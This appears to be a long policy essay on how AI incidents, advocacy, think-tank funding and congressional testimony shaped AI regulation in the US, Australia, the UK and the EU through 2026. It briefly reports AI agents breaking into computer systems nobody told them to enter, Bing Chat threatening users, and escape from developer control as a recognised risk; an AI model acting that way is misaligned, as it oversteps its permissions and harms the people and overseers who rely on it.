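An Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised compulsory incident reporting and a regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027.

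Much of this activity had begun earlier. In June, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing, and Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released the draft law described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Australian parliament set up its committee in August, before the public knew of the Medicare breach. A timeline starting in July would make some of these steps look like consequences of the attack on Hugging Face.

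The wording of the new commitments is better evidence of what prompted them than their dates are. The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The word "unintended" fits the summer's incidents, in which agents broke into systems although nobody had told them to, better than it fits legislators' fears in April about what Mythos could do to banks and government agencies.

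The effect of events is even clearer in Australia, where the Medicare breach prompted a rapid government review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese accepted all of the review's recommendations, including the reporting rule.

Politicians' explanations are weaker evidence, since a sponsor can cite an incident to justify a bill they already wanted. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the two Democratic sponsors of the proposed SAFE AI Act cited the incidents. Their Republican partner, Celeste Maloy, instead talked about clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

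Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure combines voters who fear rogue agents with voters who dislike a nearby data centre. Trahan was meanwhile reworking a bill she had written with Obernolte so that it would require more incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Either the incidents or her party's new majority could explain the change.

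### Which proposals were ready

Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI in June. By early November it had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company with its own lawyers and policy staff can have a bill ready when there is an opportunity to legislate, and legislators who adopt the bill also adopt the company's definition of the problem.

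Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. None of the incidents disclosed by then had caused damage on that scale. The draft would not let the government block a model for wrongly refusing loans to thousands of people.

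Having a proposal ready was not enough to get it adopted. In late September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but neither had become law by the end of November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for slowing AI development that month, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

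Legislators also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) announced a hearing for 2 December on "AI-enabled cyber incidents". At the hearing, Democrat Maxwell Frost argued that companies able to build such models must be responsible for securing their own systems. Burlison wanted to know first where existing laws fell short, and doubted that a regulation Congress took two or three years to write would still fit the technology.

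Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told the hearing that people had designed the test environments and issued the credentials, so the law could already hold them to a standard of reasonable care. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, points out that the main computer crime law is difficult to rely on because it requires intent, and in many of the cases nobody had asked the agent to break in anywhere.

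At the April roundtable, Frost had feared that Congress would not act until "the house is on fire", and Burlison had praised the industry. The incidents seem to have given each of them new material for a view he already held. Ansari may be an exception. She talked about war and climate in April, helped introduce the superintelligence ban in September and later called for it to top the Democrats' agenda from the first day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But she may have had other concerns in April that she did not raise at the roundtable.

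Officials' attention also led to less funding and fewer binding rules than the number of hearings might suggest. In November the federal centre that tests AI models still had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House task force, which had threatened companies in October, softened its approach in November and recommended that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. However, the companies that signed the accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and their board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027, according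 to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### Why salience need not match risk

Salience is an issue's prominence in public and political debate. In November 2026 a series of computer failures halted American air travel and disrupted Microsoft's services and some banking. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computers and ruled out cyberattacks. The transport secretary traced the grounded flights to a badly configured router.

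The failures still added to the pressure over AI. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Moira Bergin, a Democratic congressional aide, cited them as evidence that the public was "hyper aware" of the changing threat from AI. She added that members of Congress felt they must fix the problem "whatever the cause". A router error is not evidence of what AI agents can do, though she may be right that the country needs better defences.

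Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once the public regards AI as important, people will blame it for any rise in unemployment, and politicians will link it to whatever they already campaign on. Some of the risks he considers most pressing, such as misuse in biology, might produce no visible sign until something goes badly wrong. He therefore wants advocates to settle technically delicate rules quietly, before the public takes an interest. He admits to democratic qualms about this approach. They are serious, because quiet negotiation favours people who already have access to officials, and many of the industry's critics lack it.

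Present harms that accumulate slowly can become focusing events, but somebody has to gather the scattered cases into one story first. Over several years, tax officials in the Netherlands wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of software that scored applicants for risk. Each case was disastrous for the family, but few other people heard about it. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, long after the first families had lost their money.

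### Attaching a proposal to an existing priority

Whittlestone recommends that AI safety advocates who can't wait for an event present their proposals as ways to achieve something officials already want. A minister who cares only about growth might pay for staff to track AI capabilities because they would also spot commercial opportunities. One who cares about national security might pay for plans to cope with an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. She insists that the benefit to the official must be genuine, and she also wants advocates to keep blueprints ready for when an incident changes the politics.

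Researchers who study corporate power have similar opportunities. In 2021, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan she released in October 2026 to license AI companies. The plan would forbid a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would put a union representative on its board. These are old aims in antitrust and labour politics, and public alarm about AI gave her a new occasion to pursue them. The Australian committee similarly raised copyright, an unrelated issue, in its letter about the Medicare breach.

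Advocates also change how they describe the danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The events of 2023 suggest that officials may need a different message from the public, since the extinction statement reached heads of government even though it built no mass movement.

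### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing damage. Their complaint is most persuasive when it concerns institutions. A committee chair can hold only so many hearings, and an agency can hire only so many people who understand machine learning. Time and staff devoted to loss of control aren't available for wrongful benefit refusals. Critics add that AI companies benefit from the focus on future risks, since rules for hypothetical systems cost them less than rules for products they already sell. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

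Safety advocates make the opposite complaint. Amodei called the Paris summit, with its broad agenda, a missed opportunity. When Trahan and Obernolte released their draft in June 2026, a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Both complaints assume that total attention to AI is fixed. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger usually adds to concern about others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown while people talked about extinction.

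That evidence rules out only the crudest version of the claim. A ministry might have 10 people working on AI, all of them on discrimination, and then grow to 40 after a scare about catastrophe, with 15 working on discrimination. The number working on discrimination would have risen by half, while their share fell from 100% to 37.5%. That increase doesn't show whether the scare helped or hurt work on discrimination, because that depends on what the ministry would have done otherwise. If it would have stayed at 10 people, the scare added five. If it would have expanded its discrimination staff to 20 anyway, the scare left them with five fewer.

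Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in a uniform style so that only the subject would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

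The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower any rating of immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though this effect was weaker in the third. People considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones regardless of what they read.

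One result did suggest distraction, as people in the second experiment who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so the result was most likely due to chance.

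These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias, but they provide little evidence about officials. A participant could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee chair who holds a hearing on one subject has less time for others. Participants also saw the headlines only once, while an official may hear the same warnings from lobbyists for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the study leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Researchers have tested different framings on American state legislators, but a legislator's response to one message is also different from how she divides her time over a year.

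### What the laws cover

Major measures have generally dealt with both kinds of harm. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act mainly covered uses such as hiring, credit and access to benefits. During negotiations, legislators kept the original list of high-risk uses and added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and directed agencies to guard against discrimination in housing and benefits. Trump revoked the order, including both provisions, in January 2025.

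California has tended to pass separate laws for different AI risks. In autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and two weeks later SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated decisions about workers. He objected that the bill was too broad and did not cite catastrophic risk as a reason.

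The British AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in 2025, which looks like a better example of crowding out, but it kept working on other present harms, such as fraud. Ministers had come to favour security and growth, and Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris that year. Safety and ethics researchers may both have lost more attention to economic competition than to each other.

Counting laws won't settle the dispute, because a statute can cover two harms and officials can still enforce it much more against one of them. Researchers would need data on hearings and staff hours by subject, enforcement cases opened, and budgets for each programme. They could then check whether work on present harms fell below its earlier trend after a sudden event such as the attack on Hugging Face, and whether it fell further in governments that responded strongly than in those that did not. They should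 also count subjects outside AI, because a hearing on rogue agents may have replaced one on drug prices.

Repeated surveys of officials would also help. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports two rounds of such a survey, in 2022 and 2023. Researchers could add a question that requires officials to divide a fixed number of working days between catastrophic risks, present harms and all their other work.

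## What form of evidence officials can use

An official who has made time for AI still can't use every study that reaches her. A sound paper may address a question she has no power to decide, or arrive a week after the vote. Researchers in environmental policy have studied this problem for decades. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they make information more salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

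### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), an earlier and longer working paper by the same group, defines the three terms. Salience here means relevance to a choice the user faces, rather than an issue's prominence in public debate. For example, a farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because its scientists pursued questions that interested them more than they interested the governments they were advising, and those governments largely ignored it.

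Credibility means that the user believes the information meets scientific standards. Most officials can't check this themselves, so they consider who took part, whether outside interests seemed to control the process, and whether the organisation has been right before.

Legitimacy means that the user considers the process fair to the people it affects. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned an assessment that included few of their scientists and little of their perspective, and more accurate climate models would not have resolved that complaint.

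Raising one of these qualities can lower another. Suppose a government institute asks ministers which AI abilities it should test. Its results will be more salient, but opponents can say that politicians chose the tests. If the institute shuts out ministers and companies to protect its credibility, it may spend a year on a question nobody has to decide. It could add unions and civil liberties groups to its board to make the process fairer, but scientists may then suspect that its conclusions came from bargaining.

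All three can also increase together. Since the 1970s, farmers, state managers, federal geologists and university researchers in southwest Nebraska have cooperated on models of the aquifer that supplies their water. The farmers and managers pick the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping, and the geologists have other scientists review their work. Several water districts in Texas had no such arrangement, and by the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade local people that a limit was worthwhile.

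These are case studies, so they can't show how much each quality contributes. The theory is also hard to disprove. Cash and colleagues argue that research fails when any of the three qualities falls below a threshold, but they don't say where the thresholds are, so one can explain almost any ignored study afterwards by naming a quality it lacked. The three terms are more useful as questions to ask while researchers can still change the study.

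### Did AI safety researchers simply offer the right evidence?

Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, argue that the AI safety community has had so much influence on governments because it gave policymakers what they prefer. They cite the new national safety institutes and the series of international summits as signs of that influence. In their account, officials like numbers, which seem rigorous and clear, and model evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) supply them. Officials also like concrete actions, such as requiring red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and they would rather add a test to an existing standard than write a sweeping new law.

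This explanation is informed opinion from one UK workshop with 13 participants. Five were university researchers, four came from think tanks, civil society and the private sector, and only four worked for regulators. They met to discuss AI systems that form long relationships with their users, and they talked about AI safety's success because they wanted behavioural research to have a similar influence. Pi and colleagues sorted notes of the discussion into themes, and they acknowledge that their own perspective shaped the result.

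Some events fit the idea that officials heed evidence that comes in a form they can use. In 2023, governments preferred safety tests to a pause in AI development, and those tests produce numbers and required no new law. But the companies had also agreed to the tests, so ministers might have made the same choice whatever form the evidence took.

Pi and colleagues want to explain a success that includes the creation of AI safety institutes. Their main example of useful numbers is the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluation framework, but the institute's own tests can't have persuaded ministers to create it. Earlier tests of GPT-4 could have, so the argument may still hold with a different example.

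Other events suggest that officials don't generally prefer numbers. The 2023 statement on extinction contained no measurements, yet it reached heads of government. Pi and colleagues accept that the "cultural sensation" around existential risk may have helped. In 2026, officials responded quickly to a handful of incidents that they could retell as stories. The British government removed bias from its institute's remit even though AI ethics researchers had published error rates by race and sex for years.

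The preference for small additions also has exceptions. The EU AI Act is a long new law, although its drafters borrowed much from existing product safety rules. Officials may well have all three preferences, but these probably do more to help proposals that ministers already find acceptable than to create support for new ones. A proper test would compare proposals with similar political backing but different kinds of evidence.

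### A pass rate and a year in a warehouse

An example shows what officials gain and lose by relying on numbers. Suppose a labour inspectorate wants to know whether the software that manages warehouse workers gives them the rest breaks the law requires. The software plans their shifts, times each task and warns anyone who falls behind.

An evaluator could run the software on 1,000 simulated shifts and count the plans that include the break. If 970 do, the pass rate is 97%. With that many trials, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the true rate for shifts like these is probably between 96% and 98%. Writing the test might take a few months and running it a day. The inspectorate could then demand 99%, order the vendor to fix the software, and test the new version a week later.

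An ethnographer would instead spend a year in two warehouses, working beside the staff and interviewing them and their supervisors. She might find that people work through their scheduled breaks because the software counts every pause against their hourly target. New workers learn this from colleagues in their first month. Supervisors know too, but say nothing because their bonuses depend on the same targets. Software that passed all 1,000 trials could still leave these workers without a rest, and the evaluator couldn't tell, because simulated workers don't worry about getting a warning.

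The ethnographer can't say how common the problem is in other warehouses. The employer may blame one harsh supervisor rather than the software, and evidence from two warehouses may not settle the argument. Pi and colleagues add that such fieldwork takes time and expertise and depends heavily on the researcher's interpretation. By the time she has spent another year on writing and peer review, the vendor may have replaced the software.

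The inspectorate would learn most by using the two methods together. The ethnographer has shown that it should count the breaks people take rather than the breaks in their schedules. The inspectorate could now demand the scanner records of 200 warehouses and find out within weeks how often people handle packages when they should be resting. Pi and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers studying chatbots compare records of use with interviews or diaries.

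The ethnographer could also brief the inspectorate after three months, without waiting for a journal to publish her findings. She would have to protect the workers who had confided in her, and the employer might respond by ending her access.

### Who in government can judge the evidence

An agency that receives an ethnography needs someone who can judge its quality. Pi and colleagues report that many regulatory bodies have few social scientists, apart from economists in some cases. They cite earlier research for this but give no staff numbers, so the size of the shortage is unclear.

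Governments already use some kinds of social science. The UK set up its Behavioural Insights Team in 2010 to test policies, often with randomised trials, and its competition regulator has used behavioural experiments to study how Apple's and Google's default settings affect people's choices. These researchers also produce numbers, so the shortage may be worst among people who can assess interviews and long fieldwork.

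An official without such colleagues may wrongly trust a simulation more than an ethnography, because she can see that the ethnographer had to interpret what people said. A simulation's 97% pass rate seems to need no interpretation, but somebody had to decide which shifts to simulate and what counted as a pass. Researchers have similar blind spots. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers valued studies of people less than sociotechnical researchers did.

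Even a carefully run test may not measure safety. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability. Pi and colleagues cite this result, as do Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

If five models rank in the same order on a test of truthfulness as on university exams, the most "truthful" model may simply know the most. Its developer could then report better safety scores every year just by training larger models, and an official might credit the company with safety work it hadn't done. The scores would still be useful to someone who wanted accurate answers, but they would be poor evidence that the company had made its model less willing to deceive people.

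This criticism doesn't apply to every evaluation. An official who wants to know whether a model can break into a bank's computers needs a test of capability. The mistake is to treat a high score on some other capability test as proof that the model is safe.

Some harms are also much easier to test for than others. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or describe its members less favourably. An agency that tests only for insults would conclude that the bias was gone.

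### How much proof before a law?

Officials also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent advanced AI models from causing mass casualties or very large financial losses. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

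Days before the veto, 17 academics published a short statement on the same question, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, but did not say which policies were highly committal or how strong the evidence had to be.

Their best argument is that a law based on a misunderstood risk can do more harm than good. The EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order, for instance, applied extra rules to models trained with computing power above a set threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for the thresholds. A regulator with a badly chosen threshold could spend its time on harmless large models and miss a dangerous small one.

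Officials also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices can complete a step towards making a pathogen with a search engine, and 12 of 100 can do so with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is two percentage points. In that case, officials might prevent more harm by making laboratory materials harder to buy than by restricting the chatbot, because this would also stop some of the people using search engines.

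Both AI safety and AI ethics researchers have run into demands for more proof. Lofgren's letter concerned catastrophe, but Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics, said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination either. A consistent standard would have treated the two differently. On the evidence in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, bias was already causing harm, while the case for loss of control was incomplete and experts disagreed about it. (The agent attacks of 2026 have since added to the evidence on hacking.)

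Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a poor guide because people produce it selectively. Companies know the most about their models and publish what suits them. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Some evidence never gets written down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a possible design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer may show the email to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence of danger in its files, whether or not its product is safe. A government that waits for such evidence gives the company another reason not to collect it.

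A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to disregard warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring the label to list ingredients is process regulation. Officials with weak evidence may have reason to postpone a ban, but they have reason to require the label sooner.

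"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them. The UK and the US had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

This is the stronger side of the argument on disclosure, and companies' late disclosure of the 2026 agent incidents supports it. But Casper and colleagues overstate their case by calling the cost of registering a model practically negligible and the 15 measures "risk-agnostic". Somebody still has to decide what a risk assessment should cover. Most of the measures also apply only to frontier systems (the most advanced models), so they would produce no evidence about the software in the warehouse.

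Their comparison with the tobacco industry is only partly convincing. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait for better evidence, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. The comparison shows why an industry might want delay, but it isn't evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The damage to the ozone layer, which they also mention, is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, and the prediction gave them a reason to look for it.

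Selective reporting can hide a danger, as when a company doesn't disclose a failure, but it can also exaggerate one. A researcher whose funder worries about catastrophe may publish only the one alarming result out of 20 experiments. Disclosure rules would help with this too if they required testers to report every experiment they ran.

### What the two sides now agree on

The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues supported transparency requirements in 2024, thought a register of capable models might help, and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible. Casper and colleagues accept that substantive rules may need better evidence. They complained mainly that the 2024 statement gave regulators too little to do and that companies could quote it to justify delay.

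They also objected that five of the 17 signatories, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to AI companies that the statement did not disclose. The signatories later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers should have had that information, though it doesn't make the argument about marginal risk wrong.

All 17 then wrote a paper with three more scholars, which appeared in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), lead author Bommasani acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The *Science* paper mainly proposes that governments speed up the production of evidence. It recommends that companies disclose more about how they reduce risks, that outsiders test models before release and publish the test conditions, and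 that the law protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. This time the authors listed their company roles.

The new position is close to that of Casper and colleagues, but they would require independent assessments, while the Science paper proposes giving companies incentives to allow them. California has moved in the same direction. Five of the 17 signatories helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which was prepared for Newsom and published in June. That autumn Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process regulations. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

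Neither side has said how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. The 2024 statement proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings with responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help a novice make a pathogen could still agree on what to do if a trial showed that it could. They would have to settle how large an effect would count, how many trials would be needed and who would run them. The Science paper leaves the link between evidence and action largely to future work.

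Someone would also have to judge whether the conditions had been met. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving a leading machine-learning conference the main role in establishing what scientists agree on. The conference has credibility with engineers, but its legitimacy is more doubtful. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, and an ethnographer who studies warehouse workers would be unlikely to present her findings there.

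## Who carries research into government

An ethnographer who has studied warehouse workers and an engineer who has found a flaw in a safety test both have to get their findings to someone who can act on them. Most legislators don't have time to read journals or preprints, so they rely on people who can find the relevant work, explain it and vouch for it. Landry and colleagues found that many Canadian social scientists rarely or never pass on their results.

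The people who carry research into government are mostly staff advisers, think-tank experts, witnesses at hearings, lobbyists and members of expert panels. Most of them have to be selected, and the selection rules differ enough that one gatekeeper may reject a researcher whom another would accept.

### Fellows and think tanks

Congress has few staff who understand AI. Outside organisations help by funding fellows, who typically spend a year or two in a legislator's office, a federal agency or a think tank. American law has let non-profits pay such salaries since 1970.

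The practice became controversial in October 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created the year before. The three senators leading on AI legislation for then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

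Horizon chooses and trains the fellows and helps them find placements, though it says it does not direct anyone to a particular office. It looks for technical expertise, and most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, so a sociologist who studies welfare offices would have been an unusual applicant.

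Horizon also says that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. These statements are compatible, because an advertisement can attract people who already worry about catastrophe even if no one screens out other applicants.

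Deborah Raji, who studies AI at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw legislators' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Other critics saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work rather than an investment, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Open Philanthropy also argued that licensing would burden the largest companies most. Several critics thought it would burden smaller companies more, because large ones can more easily afford a licence.

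The financial charge seems weaker than the complaint about disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted the fellows' backing fully disclosed. Fortune (2023) went further and called the influence covert, which is an exaggeration, since Horizon listed the fellows and their placements on its website. But a legislator who reads a memo from her own office may well not know who pays the person who wrote it.

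AI companies pay for fellows too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia have supported a group of congressional AI fellows run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If Congress banned all such arrangements without hiring replacements, its members would have to rely more on lobbyists. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, says he would prefer permanent government experts. Some fellows become exactly that. The Senate Commerce Committee hired one full-time, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* claims that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. (Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors.)

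Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that congressional staff consult. It gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the parent of ETO, $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million that May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants.

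That April, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a plan to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the plan was not yet final. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that Romney was already afraid.

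Matheny said in October that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and a coming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. As RAND's chief executive, he had reason to talk up its influence, so a draft or an email showing that influence would be better evidence. Access also did not guarantee success. Congress passed no licensing law, and in October 2026 Pramila Jayapal was still only proposing her own licensing scheme.

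RAND told Politico that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Even if they do, a funder can still influence which questions RAND studies. A think tank with $5.5 million for risks from advanced AI will study those risks and have experts ready when a senator's office calls about them, but it may have nobody who has worked on wrongly refused benefits.

### Who testifies to Congress

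A committee's chair has the final say over who testifies, although since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) records the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were federal officials, 8.9% came from corporations, 8.5% from think tanks and universities combined, and 2.3% from labour unions.

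Committee chairs want different witnesses at different stages. Committees invited think tanks and universities at higher rates when they were exploring an issue without a bill. Once they had a bill, they turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose testimony could show who would support the bill and whom it would affect. Researchers therefore have a better chance of testifying early, before legislators have committed themselves, when a finding can also most easily change what the bill says.

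Congress has also made itself more dependent on outsiders. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses afterwards. Committees seem to need some expertise of their own to find outside experts.

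Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight worked only for technology companies, three combined such work with research, and two had left the industry. Even if all 13 are counted, industry's share is 62%, and that includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee whom the subcommittee invited to a hearing for insiders.

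Sorting these witnesses into Ban and colleagues' categories, and leaving out people who worked for government, gives a fairer comparison:

| Witnesses from outside government | AI hearings, 2023–2024 | All hearings, 1960–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32% |
| Universities and think tanks | 7 of 20 (35%) | 16% |
| Unions, membership groups and non-profits | 0 of 20 | 37% |
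| Others | 1 of 20 (5%) | 15% |

Business had almost twice its usual share. Researchers had more than twice theirs, as one would expect at hearings that mostly explored an issue. The groups that disappeared were those that usually speak for workers, consumers and patients. (One of the academics, David Evan Harris, also advised a Californian initiative on technology and democracy, so a stricter count might find one non-profit witness.)

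These are only six hearings by one subcommittee, and "business" covers several opposing interests. Publishers and broadcasters testified at the hearing on journalism, and they had their own complaints about AI companies. None of the three company heads at the hearing on election deepfakes ran a rival to OpenAI, and a firm that sells tools for detecting deepfakes may profit from a law against deepfakes.

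Among the researchers, those worried about catastrophe were well represented. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified at the second hearing. Leach classes only one witness, Margaret Mitchell, as an AI ethics researcher. But critics of the industry also reached lawmakers in other ways. Raji, for example, attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023.

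Experts who testified did not always persuade senators. At the hearing with Bengio and Russell, Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he did not think one would happen. Senators also repeated some claims without their qualifications. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

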